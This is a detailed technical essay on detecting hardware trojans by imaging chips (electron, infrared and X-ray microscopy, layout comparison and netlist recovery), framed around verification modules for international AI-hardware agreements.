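A single electron beam has a limited imaging speed. Electrons repel one another, so increasing the current blurs the beam, and the detector can process only a limited number of signals per second. Eberle, Mikula and colleagues increased the speed by close to two orders of magnitude by using many beams side by side (*High-resolution, high-throughput imaging with a multibeam scanning electron microscope*, 2015). They demonstrated the method on samples including semiconductor wafers.

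Commercial machines have up to 91 beams. Courbon estimates that one would have cut the overnight scan to less than ten minutes. ZEISS's product page *Speed revolution* gives about six hours for 1 square centimetre at 3.5 nm per pixel. That is roughly 0.24 µs per pixel for each beam, so the figure depends on a short dwell time as well as the number of beams. At 1 µs per pixel, the scan would take about 25 hours, compared with 94 days for a single beam.

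The team that delayered a 10 nm chip from the back used one of these machines, which had difficulty resolving the small features. Resolution would be less of a concern on a 90 nm module, and 91 beams could in principle scan all 16 layers of the million-cell circuit in an hour and a half. Removing the layers would then probably take longer than imaging them.

*Hardware Trust and Assurance through Reverse Engineering* (Botero, Wilson and colleagues) describes multi-beam microscopes as not widely available and several times more expensive than standard ones. It also warns of petabytes of data in a single day. ZEISS's rate of 1.5 TB per hour comes to 36 TB per day, which is a lot for a laboratory to store but well short of a petabyte.

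### Ordinary light

An optical microscope photographs a whole tile in one exposure. A 20-megapixel camera can record an image in a fraction of a second, while an electron beam with a dwell time of 1 µs per pixel needs 20 seconds to record the same number of pixels. Optical microscopes are also cheap and don't need a vacuum.

The wavelength of light limits the detail an optical microscope can show. Two points blur together when they are closer than about λ/(2 × NA), where λ is the wavelength and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens collects. With violet light at 400 nm and a good lens in air (NA = 0.95), this distance is about 210 nm. The finest layers of a 180 nm chip are therefore at the edge of what visible light can show, and those of a 90 nm chip are beyond it.

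For much older processes, such as the 6502's, optical images are enough. Courbon mentions earlier work that recovered a cipher circuit equivalent to 400 NAND gates from optical images. On newer chips, optical imaging may still work for the wide upper wires. Courbon cautions that the surface must be well polished and that the shallow depth of focus makes large areas difficult to photograph.

### Infrared light through the back of the chip

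Silicon blocks visible light but becomes transparent at wavelengths between about 1,000 and 1,100 nm. Huang's method, called IRIS, uses this to see inside chips already soldered to a circuit board. Infrared light at 1,070 nm enters through the back of the chip, reflects off the lowest metal layers and returns to an ordinary digital camera from which Huang removed the infrared filter. IRIS requires a package that leaves the back of the silicon exposed. Many phone chips have such packages, and the designers of a verification module could specify one.

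The sharpest images in Huang's paper have a scale of about 1.1 µm per pixel, close to the resolution limit for this infrared wavelength. A 28 nm gate is too small to make out, but memory arrays, data converters and input/output circuits are easy to identify and count. Because the wavelength fixes the resolution, feature size doesn't cancel out here. A cell 30 feature widths tall measures 0.8 µm at 28 nm but 5.4 µm, or about five pixels, at 180 nm. Infrared might therefore show individual cells at 180 nm, but not the wiring inside them.

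Huang proposes combining infrared imaging with a self-test built into the chip, because the images alone probably wouldn't reveal small trojans. A trojan would need extra circuitry to produce the correct answers to the test, and the more internal state the test covers, the larger that circuitry has to be. Huang estimates that at 28 nm, a few bits of extra state would change several square micrometres of the chip, enough to alter the infrared image. The estimate is rough and assumes that the extra logic sits in one place. The method would miss trojans that change only the dopants.

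A later post on Huang's blog, bunniestudios' *On Reading SRAMs in IR Images, and Establishing Bounds on Trust* (2026), applies the method to hidden memory by examining the Baochip-1x, a 22 nm chip with partly public source code. A designer could hide several kilobytes of memory on such a chip without changing its size, and make it respond only to a secret sequence of words. Infrared images reveal any additional memory block, because even the smallest is far larger than the finest detail the images can resolve.

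An extra row inside an existing memory block is harder to find. Huang calls detection "a coin toss" if the attacker can alter the memory design at the factory, with better odds on older nodes. By this estimate, inspection reduces the possible hidden memory from kilobytes to a few dozen bytes. That is still enough to hold a copy of a secret key, which is a concern for a module that signs certificates.

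The equipment is cheap and fast. *Open-IRIS* (Becker, 2025) describes a motorised system built for under $1,000, with a resolution of 3.47 µm at its higher magnification. Huang's automated version scans a chip in minutes, according to *Andrew "bunnie" Huang's IRIS Robot Peers Behind Silicon Chips*. Chips packaged for this kind of inspection are also on sale. A board with one of them, the Baochip-1x, costs $9.50 (CNX Software, *Dabao board features open-source hardware Baochip-1x RISC-V MCU (Crowdfunding)*, 2026).

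Finer infrared images require more elaborate optics. *Rapid mapping of digital integrated circuit logic gates via multi-spectral backside imaging* (2016) describes placing a silicon hemisphere, called a solid immersion lens, against the back of the chip. Light's wavelength is about 3.5 times shorter in silicon than in air, which lowers the theoretical resolution limit for 1,070 nm light to about 150 nm. That might be enough to tell types of gate apart on a mature chip, but it is too coarse for the finest wires at 90 nm.

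Infrared inspection can't replace full inspection at any of the nodes considered here, but inspectors can use it on every module, including those already installed, and compare each one with a sample they have taken apart.

### X-rays

X-rays have wavelengths short enough to show the smallest features, and they can pass through the wiring, so no layers need to be removed. In ptychography, the sharpest X-ray method, a laser-like beam illuminates overlapping spots on the chip, and a detector records the pattern of X-rays scattered from each one. Software then searches for the structure that best fits all the patterns. Repeating this at many angles produces a three-dimensional image.

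*The Naked Chip* (Levi and Aeppli, 2022) describes two experiments that Levi, Aeppli and colleagues published in 2017 and 2019 (Mirko Holler was first author). In the first, the team cut a cylinder 10 µm wide from a 22 nm Intel processor and imaged its wiring at the Swiss Light Source, a synchrotron. A synchrotron is a building-sized machine that produces X-rays by bending the path of fast electrons. In the second, they tilted and rotated a flat piece of a 16 nm chip in the beam, so they didn't have to cut out a cylinder. As a test, they had altered one wiring layer in the design file, and the mismatch with the X-ray image was obvious.

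The X-rays in these experiments penetrate only about 30 µm. Dies can be more than 700 µm thick, so a laboratory still has to remove the chip from its package and thin the silicon. This preparation leaves the wiring intact, but the module is unlikely to go back into service. A high X-ray dose can also deform the sample.

Speed is the larger problem. Scanning a 0.3 by 0.3 mm area at a resolution of 500 nm took 30 hours, and scanning a region 40 µm wide at 19 nm took 60 hours. Reconstructing the image adds more time. For *Attentional Ptycho-Tomography (APT) for three-dimensional nanoscale X-ray imaging* (2022), researchers at Argonne National Laboratory in the US scanned a 25 by 93 µm piece of a 16 nm chip in 12.5 hours, and conventional reconstruction then took 362 hours on eight graphics processors. They made this image as a reference for a machine-learning method designed to need less data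 and computing.

X-ray imaging can also be done without a synchrotron. In *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector*, Fonseca, Levine and colleagues (2026) fired the beam of a modified electron microscope at a thin platinum film on the back of a 130 nm chip to produce X-rays right next to the wiring. They imaged about 1,200 cubic micrometres in just over ten hours, at a resolution of 75 to 80 nm, which was enough to show wires 160 nm wide. By their analysis, two hours would have given comparable quality. They had first thinned the sample to six circuit layers and 8.6 µm of silicon, so this method also destroys the chip.

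The table extends these rates to a 5 by 5 mm die. The X-ray scans record all the layers in the sample at once, while the electron microscopes record one layer at a time.

| Method | Level of detail | Reported scan | Same rate over 25 mm² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-beam SEM | 65 nm pixels | 97 mm² in 8.5 hours | 2.2 hours per layer |
| 91-beam SEM, maker's figure | 3.5 nm pixels | 100 mm² in 6 hours | 1.5 hours per layer |
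| Laboratory X-ray | 75–80 nm resolution | About 360 µm² in 10 hours | About 80 years |
| Synchrotron, coarse scan | 500 nm resolution | 0.09 mm² in 30 hours | About 11 months |
| Synchrotron, fine scan | 19 nm resolution | 40 µm wide in 60 hours | More than 100 years |
| Synchrotron, Argonne | 14 nm voxels (3D pixels) | 2,300 µm² in 12.5 hours | About 15 years |

Newer experiments are sharper and faster. Physics Today's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* (2024) reports a resolution of 4 nm at the Swiss Light Source. Collecting the data took 40 hours, which a facility upgrade could in theory reduce to one. The US Department of Energy's *One Day’s Work in an Hour* (2026) describes a microscope at Brookhaven National Laboratory that produces a full 3D image in about an hour instead of a day, with a resolution below 20 nm on a microelectronics sample. These images still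 cover small samples. Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues acknowledge in *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography* (2025) that such methods are too slow for large-scale chip inspection.

Levi and Aeppli expect brighter sources and better optics to increase the usable X-ray beam by a factor of up to 10,000 one day. If scan speed rose by the same factor, the fine scan in the table would take four or five days instead of more than a century. Detectors and stages would have to be fast enough to match, and the faster scan would not shorten the computing. At the rate of the Argonne reconstruction, the same eight processors would take more than 400 years to process a 25 mm² die, although the work can be split among many more machines.

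Few laboratories have a suitable X-ray source, but the US and China, the states most likely to negotiate over AI hardware, both do. The US has several. *Sub-8-nm resolution AKB-mirror-based hard X-ray ptychography via generalized Wirtinger projections* (2026) reports a resolution below 8 nm at China's High Energy Photon Source, near Beijing, on a test pattern rather than a chip. Each side could therefore examine samples at home. A state without a synchrotron would have to send its samples abroad, and Huang warns that a chip sent by courier passes through many strangers' hands. For now, Levi and Aeppli recommend using high-resolution X-rays on small areas of interest. In a module inspection, that could mean X-raying a second sample of a spot where the electron microscope images don't match the layout file.

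## Comparing a chip with its published layout from 90 to 28 nanometres

*Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2023) describes one of the few public tests of layout comparison on full-sized chips. The team photographed the transistor layer of four chips, made at 90, 65, 40 and 28 nm, and searched each for ten small differences from its layout file. Dorschel and colleagues later reanalysed the images with a different method, which helps separate the effect of the process node from that of the software.

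### Ten changes in each layout file

Thorben Moos had designed the four chips during a doctorate and still had the layout files. Nobody could alter the finished chips, so Moos altered the files instead, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* (2023). This makes little difference to the comparison, because a mismatch looks the same whichever side has changed. Moos played the attacker, or "red team". The "blue team" searched without knowing what had changed or where.

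Every change swapped one cell for another of the same size. *Back-Side SEM Images and Respective Modified GDSII Chip Designs* (2022), the record of the published data, lists four changes to filler cells and six to working cells on each chip. Filler cells contain no logic and only close gaps in a row. To the blue team, the four filler changes looked as if the factory had added a gate in an empty spot, and the other six as if it had replaced one gate with another. The 40 changes were spread over 3.41 million cells, or about one change per 85,000 cells.

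Puschner and colleagues assume that the original design is free of backdoors, as any layout comparison must.

### One layer, photographed from the back

The team milled the package open, dissolved the silicon from the back with choline hydroxide and scanned the exposed transistor layer with an electron microscope. The images show bright dots, which both studies call vias, where metal meets the transistors, and grey oxide trenches between them, but they don't show the wiring.

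The team then had to line up several thousand image tiles with the layout file. The images were mirrored because they showed the chip from behind. Small stitching errors had also distorted the whole picture into a slight trapezoid, so the software had to correct its perspective as well as shift, rotate and scale it. According to the instructions for emsec's *ChipSuite*, the team's published software, the user should check the alignment by eye on every fifth tile, enter corrections and then adjust the brightness thresholds, spending no more than a day on fine-tuning. A run then takes less than two hours on a laptop.

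Once the images are aligned, the software uses the cell outlines in the layout file to cut out a picture of every cell. If the file lists a cell as filler, the software checks the picture for vias, because a filler cell should have none. It compares pictures of working cells with a reference picture of the same cell type, a method called template matching, and raises an alarm if the two differ too much. For cell types that look similar, an extra step compares only the vias.

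The software took its reference pictures from the chip under test, using the first example of each cell type. States inspecting a shared module would have the complete layout file, including the shapes inside each cell, and could take the references from that file instead. The check would then not depend on any part of the chip being genuine.

### Detection at each node

| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
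|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area compared | 2.089 mm² | 1.848 mm² | 1.052 mm² | 0.962 mm² |
| Cells | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Imaging time | about 34 hours | about 23 hours | about 53 hours | about 36 hours |
| Computing time | about 2 hours | about 3 hours | about 5 hours | about 4 hours |
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| False alarms for added cells | 0 | 0 | 4 | 17 |
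| Replaced cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms for replaced cells | 136 | 6 | 11 | 343 |

The blue team found every added cell at every node. Replaced cells were harder to find, and the team missed three of the six at 28 nm. Team member Steffen Becker told COMPAMED, a trade fair for medical technology suppliers, that added cells are the most likely form of trojan.

All three misses were on the 28 nm chip, which is unlikely to be due to chance alone, although three is a small number. If the 24 replaced cells had been equally hard to find, the probability of this would be about 1%. But they weren't equally hard, because some pairs of cells look much more alike than others. Moos placed the changes at random, so the 28 nm chip may have received more difficult ones.

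Even at 28 nm, the software wrongly flagged only about one cell in 4,300 as replaced. An analyst could check all 517 false alarms across the four chips in about an hour and a half, spending ten seconds on each.

Dust or debris affected 161 cells. Dirt does more harm on a newer chip because the cells are smaller. A round speck 10 µm across covers about 17 cells at 90 nm and 120 at 28 nm. The inspector can't check a covered cell on that sample, so dirt can hide a real change. Becker expects a clean room and a microscope designed for imaging chips to help, but told COMPAMED that a better microscope would cost millions of dollars.

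Becker also considered the method worthwhile only where there is already a concrete suspicion, because it is complex and expensive. A commercial buyer may rarely have such a suspicion. When two states suspect each other's chip makers, the suspicion is there from the start, and they have only a few module designs to check.

### The scan-time formula and the actual hours

The formula in the previous section predicts that, with fixed microscope settings, scan time per square millimetre rises as features shrink, while scan time per cell stays about the same. This relies on a given cell covering a similar number of feature squares at every node, where a feature square has sides equal to the node's nominal length, such as 28 nm at the 28 nm node. The four chips allow a rough test of both points.

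| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area per cell | 4.6 µm² | 3.2 µm² | 1.1 µm² | 0.66 µm² |
| Area per cell in feature squares | 570 | 770 | 720 | 840 |
| Imaging hours per mm² | 16 | 12 | 50 | 37 |
| Imaging hours per million cells | 75 | 40 | 58 | 25 |
| Imaging time per feature square | 475 µs | 189 µs | 290 µs | 106 µs |

The assumption about area holds fairly well. The average area per cell is seven times larger at 90 nm than at 28 nm, compared with the tenfold increase implied by the node names. Some variation is expected because the four designs have different mixes of gates. A circuit moved from 28 to 90 nm might therefore need a little less than ten times the area.

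These areas per cell are somewhat below the 1,000 feature squares in the earlier example, probably because the counts include filler cells. Ruhr University Bochum puts the number of standard cells examined at more than 1.5 million, less than half of the 3.41 million in the slides. Counting only working cells roughly doubles both the area and the imaging time per cell.

The imaging times fit less well. With fixed microscope settings, the hours per square millimetre should have risen tenfold from 90 to 28 nm, but they only slightly more than doubled. The hours per million cells should have risen by about half, because the cells on the 28 nm chip cover more feature squares, but they fell by two-thirds. The most likely explanation is that the team used different settings for different chips. These figures therefore can't confirm that scan time per cell is independent of the node, but they show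 that a smaller node doesn't always mean more hours per cell.

Imaging settings can easily have an effect this large. The University of Florida's *Trojan Scanner* (2021), a set of lecture slides, lists imaging times for a 130 nm chip measuring 1.5 by 1.5 mm. At a slow 100 µs per pixel, the time ranges from 32 seconds to almost 31 days, depending on the magnification and the number of pixels in each image.

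The microscope settings can be roughly estimated from the size of the published data set, which is 300.3 GiB unpacked, or about 322 billion bytes. If nearly all of this is image data at one byte per pixel, the microscope recorded about 322 billion pixels in 146 hours, or one every 1.6 µs, which is a normal dwell time. After allowing for the 10% overlap between tiles, this gives an average of about ten pixels across each feature. If the dwell time was the same for all four chips, the 90 nm chip had about 15 pixels across each feature and the 28 nm chip about 7.

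The comparison between nodes was therefore probably uneven. The 28 nm chip received less than a quarter as much scan time per feature square as the 90 nm chip, which may help explain its noisier images. Giving it the same scan time per feature square would have taken about 160 hours instead of 36. Two governments could spend that week of microscope time on one layer of a chip smaller than 1 mm² if the result mattered.

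Images of this quality also take longer than the 8.6 hours per million cells in the earlier example. Puschner and colleagues needed 25 to 75 hours.

### Finding all the replaced cells in the same images

Dorschel and colleagues found the three cells that the 2023 test missed. They did not use machine learning or a better microscope, which the 2023 team had hoped would catch the cells. Their method reduces each cell to the positions of its vias and works in three steps.

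First, software locates the vias. On the three older chips, a fixed brightness threshold is enough. On the noisier 28 nm images, the software gradually lowers the threshold, so that bright spots appear and eventually merge. It counts spots that stay separate over a wide range of thresholds as vias and treats those that soon merge into a neighbour as noise.

Second, the software builds a reference for each type of cell from 50 examples. It overlays the examples and keeps only the vias that appear in most of them, which removes dust and random noise. A person then checks the references, fewer than 10% of which needed correcting.

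Third, the software compares each cell on the chip with the reference for its own type and those for other types, and raises an alarm only if another type fits better. A stray bright spot usually makes a cell fit every reference slightly worse, so it rarely changes which type fits best.

| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced cells found, new method | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
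| False alarms, new method | 30 | over 5,000 | 16 | 91 |
| False alarms, 2023 method | 136 | 6 | 11 | 343 |
| Time to locate vias | 1 hour | 1.5 hours | 2.5 hours | 20 hours |
| Manual review | 2–3 hours | 2–3 hours | 2–4 hours | 2–4 hours |

The new method missed nothing. It raised fewer false alarms than template matching at 90 and 28 nm, slightly more at 40 nm and far more at 65 nm, where it misidentified bright flaws in the images as vias. An analyst spending ten seconds on each alarm would need 14 hours to check 5,000. Template matching is less affected by the flaws because it also uses the shape of the trenches, and Dorschel and colleagues recommend using both methods together.

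All these computing times are for a laptop. Locating the vias took between 2 and 3 hours per million cells for the three older chips, and almost 14 with the slower technique for the 28 nm chip. Twenty hours is no obstacle on a chip of this size, and a more powerful computer would take less time.

The perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks. Moos, Becker and Christof Paar worked on both studies, so the second test was probably not blind in the way the first was. It also used only six replaced cells per chip, and a method that misses more than a third of them on average would still find all six about 5% of the time.

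### Cells that look alike

Random replacements also say little about an attacker who deliberately chooses a replacement that is hard to see. To measure how bad this could get, Dorschel and colleagues compared all pairs of cells that have the same width but different functions. They scored the similarity of each pair as

*s* = *m* / (*m* + *u*)

where *m* is the number of via positions that match and *u* is the number of vias left without a partner. Two cells with 12 matching positions and 4 unmatched vias score 0.75. A score of 1 means that the via patterns are identical as far as the method can tell.

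| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average similarity | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Pairs with a score of 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Highest score | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Cells on the chip that belong to a pair scoring 1 | 8,298 | 0 | 31 | 9,631 |

Most of the look-alikes are gates with opposite outputs, such as XOR, which outputs 1 when its two inputs differ, and XNOR, which outputs 1 when they match. Such gates can contain the same parts in nearly the same places. The researchers found that swapping two or three look-alike cells would be enough to disable the access controls of a small open-source processor, though they didn't manufacture the altered designs.

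They also tested how often their method would miss a swap between the most similar cells on each chip. At 90 nm, it missed almost all swaps in the one identical pair and caught nearly all swaps in the next nine pairs. At 28 nm, it did badly on the five identical pairs and much better from the sixth onwards. The 65 nm chip had no identical pairs, but the method missed about half of the swaps in two of the ten most similar pairs because the images were poor.

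A chip's exposure depends on how often it uses look-alike gates, as well as on how many look-alike pairs its library contains. The 90 nm library has only one identical pair, but the 90 nm chip uses those two gates so often that they make up 1.8% of its cells. The five pairs at 28 nm make up 0.7% of that chip's cells. By this measure, the oldest chip was the most exposed of the four.

### The node or the library?

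Dorschel and colleagues conclude that look-alike cells are mainly a property of the library and that better images alone won't remove them. They also expect the problem to get worse as features shrink, because tighter packing forces cells into a more regular pattern and leaves fewer places for vias. Their data support the first conclusion better than the second.

Averaging 50 examples of each cell removes most of the random noise, so poor images are unlikely to explain the high similarity at 28 nm. Library size alone can't explain it either. A larger library contains more pairs of cells, which makes an identical pair more likely but wouldn't raise the average similarity.

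However, the study has only one library for each node, and the older three show no steady trend. Average similarity barely changes between 90 and 40 nm. The 65 nm library has no identical pair but has more very similar pairs than the 90 and 40 nm libraries. The 40 nm library has the fewest very similar cells of all four. The result at 28 nm could reflect that manufacturing generation or the habits of one group of library designers. Earlier work that Dorschel and colleagues cite doesn't settle the question. Liu and colleagues found no identical via patterns in a 55 nm library but warned that many of its cells look alike.

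A better test would compare several libraries from different factories at the same node. Parties planning a verification module could run it on their candidate libraries before choosing a process. If the factory discloses where the vias sit in each cell, the parties can calculate the similarity scores without taking a chip apart.

### An exclusion list

Designers can also leave out the look-alike cells. Design software accepts a list of forbidden cells and builds the same logic from others. At 28 nm, Dorschel and colleagues excluded all nine cell types in the five identical pairs, each in eight variants, from the layout of the open-source processor. Area grew by 0.013%, timing worsened by 0.047% and power rose by 0.022%.

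The factory still has the forbidden cells in its library, so an attacker could use one. But that cell would no longer resemble any cell that belongs in the design, and the inspector could see the mismatch. Both cells in a lookalike pair have to be forbidden, because if the design kept one, the other would still be available in the factory's library.

The overhead might be higher for other designs. The processor had to run at only 50 MHz, so the design software was free to choose slower or less direct combinations of gates. A faster module would leave it less freedom. At least five more pairs at 28 nm have a score of 0.99 and differ by about one via. Inspectors can tell these cells apart in clean images, but a speck of dust could hide the difference. Excluding these pairs too would make inspection more robust, but nobody has measured the added overhead.

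Dorschel and colleagues would prefer factories to adopt a design rule that each type of cell must have its own via pattern. Several states commissioning a module together could make this a condition of the order.

With an exclusion list and the newer software, detection is a weaker reason to choose 90 nm over 28 nm than the 2023 results suggested. The older process still gives cleaner images, is less affected by dust and needs less computing. The 65 nm results show that a badly prepared sample can cause more problems than a smaller node.

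### Doping and analogue changes

This kind of inspection would miss some changes at any node. For example, a gate with altered doping may behave differently even though its vias and trenches look normal in every image either team used.

Electron microscopes can show differences in doping under the right conditions. Dorschel and colleagues expect such images to be extremely costly to obtain at uniform quality over a whole die, because this would presumably require more careful preparation, longer scans and more samples. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) also describes detection as possible in theory but extremely difficult in practice, especially for large designs on the newest processes.

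A small module on a mature process avoids both of those complications. Researchers have also made some progress since 2015. For example, DiBattista and colleagues imaged dopant types on a 10 nm chip. Picking out one altered transistor among a million is harder, and harder still if the amount of dopant has changed but not the type. Inspectors would also have to take these images before they etch away the silicon, or use another sample. If they can't cover the whole die, they could limit the dopant scan to the module's most sensitive blocks.

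In *Survey of Recent Developments for Hardware Trojan Detection*, Jain, Zhou and Guin treat analogue trojans as a separate class from trojans built out of ordinary logic. Analogue trojans can be very small, and software that only checks whether each cell is of the right type isn't designed to find them. Unlike a change in doping, an added analogue part has a physical shape, so it should appear as a discrepancy if inspectors image every layer finely enough and compare all the shapes with the layout file. The files that Puschner and colleagues published contain only cell outlines from the standard-cell area, so comparisons based on them can't cover memory blocks or analogue circuits elsewhere on a chip.

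Electrical tests are cheap and can detect some changes that images miss. Dorschel and colleagues recommend using them routinely alongside inspection but not in place of it, because a trojan that activates only on a rare trigger can pass them.

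## Recovering the circuit from the images

A chip whose cells all match the layout file can still have a trojan in its wiring. Puschner et al. and Dorschel et al. compared only the transistor layer, so a factory could have rerouted a wire in the metal above without affecting their results. To check for this, inspectors have to image the wiring too and work out which cells it connects, which produces a netlist. Without a trusted layout file, they also have to identify every cell from the images alone.

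### From tiles to a stack of layers

Each layer of an advanced chip takes tens of thousands of images, according to James. Software aligns each pair of neighbouring tiles by their overlap, but it also has to make all the pairs fit together. A layer of 20 by 20 tiles has 760 seams but only 399 unknown positions, because one tile is the fixed point. The software looks for the positions that best fit all 760 alignments. An alignment that fits badly with the rest is probably a false match, and TechInsights leaves it out instead of correcting it by hand.

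Matching the seams between 567 tiles of 16,384 by 16,384 pixels took 33 hours on an ordinary processor, about 3 hours on a graphics processor and 17 minutes on rented cloud computers. The million-cell circuit in the section on imaging time has a little over three times as many pixels across its 16 layers, so a graphics processor would need roughly ten hours, compared with the nearly six days the microscope would need to scan it.

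Software then stacks the layer images. According to Karadağ and colleagues, it picks anchor points that appear in two adjacent layers and warps one image to fit the other. If wires and gaps are both 90 nm wide, an alignment error of about 135 nm puts a via on the neighbouring wire. If both are 28 nm wide, an error of 42 nm is enough.

### Recognising wires, vias and cells

Next, software has to segment the images, labelling each pixel as part of a wire, a via or the insulator between them. Each would have its own shade of grey in an ideal image, but real images are noisy and unevenly bright, so the shades overlap.

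Vias can be particularly difficult to detect because they take up very few pixels. TechInsights takes two sets of images of each region, one adjusted for wires and one for vias, and found simple brightness thresholds too inaccurate for its purposes. *SAMSEM* (Gehrmann, Ricker and colleagues, 2026) instead treats vias as reliably detectable with thresholds or machine learning, and concentrates on wires. Feature size probably explains much of this disagreement, since TechInsights described work at 5 nm and the chips in *SAMSEM* range from 200 to 20 nm. Dorschel and colleagues found that thresholds worked from 90 to 40 nm but not at 28 nm.

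TechInsights also applies a filter that removes small bridges between wires and closes small gaps. This makes sense for studying a competitor's chip, where such details are usually flaws in the image. In a search for trojans, the filter could erase the evidence, because an attacker's change might be a small bridge or gap.

Software identifies each cell by comparing it with reference pictures. If it has none, it groups cells that look alike, and an analyst works out the function of each group. Hensoldt Cyber's *OevIT Vorstudien Los 4 Lieferketten* (2026), a supply-chain study for Germany's Cyberagentur, says this work is manual because factories usually keep their cell libraries confidential. States that commission a verification module could require the factory to disclose its library.

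Finally, software follows each wire through its vias to the terminals of the cells and records which terminals share a connection.

### A worked example with four cells

Suppose the transistor layer shows four cells in a row. The first has two transistors, one between the supply voltage and the output and one between the output and ground. This is an inverter, which turns a 0 into a 1 and a 1 into a 0. The other three cells each have two transistors in parallel between the supply and the output, and two in series between the output and ground. The output falls to 0 only when both inputs are 1, so these are NAND gates.

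Leaving aside the power lines, the wiring images show seven separate connections. Three of them, *a*, *b* and *s*, come from elsewhere on the chip, and *y* leads away. The other three, *n1* to *n3*, run between the cells. The netlist is:

| Cell | Type | Inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Inverter | *s* | *n1* |
| 2 | NAND | *a*, *n1* | *n2* |
| 3 | NAND | *b*, *s* | *n3* |
| 4 | NAND | *n2*, *n3* | *y* |

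Working through the possible inputs shows that *y* equals *a* when *s* is 0 and *b* when *s* is 1, so the circuit is a selector, although it isn't labeled as one in the images.

A simple rule check finds some recognition errors. If the software misses the via at the inverter's output, cell 2 has an input that nothing drives. If it detects a false bridge between *n2* and *n3*, two outputs drive the same wire.

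But suppose the software mistakes the inverter for a buffer, a cell that passes its input on unchanged. Every wire still has exactly one driver and the recovered circuit is valid, but it computes a different function. *y* is now 1 only when *s* is 1 and at least one of *a* and *b* is 1. An analyst who doesn't know the original design has little reason to suspect a mistake.

### How errors grow with the chip

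These four cells have 11 terminals, each of which needs at least one via. With the wires and higher-layer vias included, ten per cell is a reasonable round number. If there are *n* wires and vias, and the software misreads each with probability *e*, the expected number of errors is *e* × *n*.

Gehrmann and colleagues provide realistic values for *e*. They adapted an image model from Meta to chip images, using 48 metal layers from 14 chips. After training on images from all 14, the model had an error rate of 0.62% on other images of the same chips. In a separate test, they trained it on seven of the chips and measured an error rate of 5.53% on the other seven. The table uses these rates as errors per wire, on the assumption that vias are equally hard to read.

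| Chance of misreading each wire or via | Expected errors with 100,000 cells | Expected errors with 1 billion cells |
|---|---|---|
| 5.53% | 55,300 | 553 million |
| 0.62% | 6,200 | 62 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 1 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 | 10,000 |

At one minute per correction, an analyst would need about 100 hours to fix 6,200 errors and about 500 working years to fix 62 million. Hensoldt Cyber suggests that the error rate in a recovered netlist should stay below 1%. On the small chip, that limit would still allow up to 10,000 errors.

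A perfect netlist is much harder to get. If errors are independent, its probability is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. For a 90% chance of a perfect result, the software could misread at most about one wire or via in 10 million on the small chip, and one in 100 billion on the large one. Real errors tend to cluster, because one speck of dust or one bad seam can spoil many connections at once. Clusters are easier to notice than single errors.

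The process node affects this calculation mainly through *e*. A circuit has about the same number of connections at 90 nm as at 28 nm, but the older process gives clearer images, which lowers *e*.

### Why pixel accuracy misleads

In an image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, with wires and gaps both 5 pixels wide, a false bridge across one gap might cover 25 pixels. The software would then have classified 99.9975% of the pixels correctly but joined two wires that should be separate. If it instead drew every wire one pixel too wide on each side, it would misclassify one pixel in five but still get every connection right.

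Chip analysts therefore also count "electrically significant differences", a measure that Gehrmann and colleagues credit to Trindade and colleagues. These are breaks in a wire, bridges between wires, missed wires and detected wires that don't exist. Before it was trained on chip images, Meta's model classified 64% of pixels correctly but had an error rate of 75.6% by this measure. Gehrmann and colleagues trained it with an extra penalty for breaks and bridges. On chips like those in the training set, its error rate fell to 0.72%, compared with 4.44% for the best earlier method they could reproduce. On unfamiliar chips, the earlier method had an error rate of 22.25%.

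This measure suits netlist recovery, but it does not capture changes that leave every connection in place. A factory could make a wire so thin that it fails after a year, or move it close enough to a neighbour to pick up its signal. Inspectors who have the layout file should also compare the widths and positions of wires.

The gap between 0.72% and 5.53% also suggests that states could make inspection easier by making all their modules on one process and training recognition software on spare chips from that process. *Overcoming Data Scarcity and Confidentiality in Hardware Assurance via Synthetic Generation* (2026) uses artificial images because real ones are hard to obtain, and Gehrmann and colleagues couldn't publish their own image collection for legal reasons. Artificial images generated from a layout file come with correct labels, but models trained on one chip still transfer poorly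 to others.

Karadağ and colleagues propose making open-source designs with openly published design kits, then releasing the images together with the correct answers. One such kit, sky130, is for a 130 nm process, well within the mature range. Every party could use a verification module built with it to train its software, and trade secrets would not prevent this.

### Checking against a known design

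In blind recovery, where the original design is unknown, analysts have to find the errors before they can correct them. If they have the published design, software can compare it with the recovered netlist, and each difference shows them where to look for an error. The tools that Hensoldt Cyber describes get the expected netlist from the layout file by extracting the transistors and matching them to gates.

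Software can compare the recovered circuit with the design by running an equivalence check. It splits both circuits at their flip-flops, which it can match by their position on the die. It then takes the cone of logic that feeds each flip-flop and either proves that both versions give the same output for every input or finds an input for which they differ. In the four-cell example with the misread inverter, setting *s* to 0 and *a* to 1 gives *y* = 1 in the design but 0 in the recovered circuit. The analyst then checks the images of those four cells to see whether the software made a mistake or the factory built something different from the design.

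An equivalence check can miss extra gates that don't affect any output, such as a circuit that leaks a key through its power use. Inspectors should therefore also match the two netlists gate by gate and wire by wire. *Verification of Physical Chip Layouts Using GDSII Design Data* describes an algorithm that works one step earlier, comparing the recovered layout with the original file.

Inspectors can tolerate more errors when they have a known design to compare against. The number of false alarms still grows with the size of the chip, but checking 6,200 of them at ten seconds each takes 17 hours. The software misses a real change to one wire or via only if it misreads that exact spot in a way that matches the published design. For a change in a random place, the chance of this is no more than about the error rate *e*, however large the chip is. Software that gets 0.62% of connections wrong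 is far too inaccurate to recover a circuit perfectly without a known design, but it would catch more than 99% of such changes. A careful attacker would pick a spot that is hard to read, so the real detection rate could be lower.
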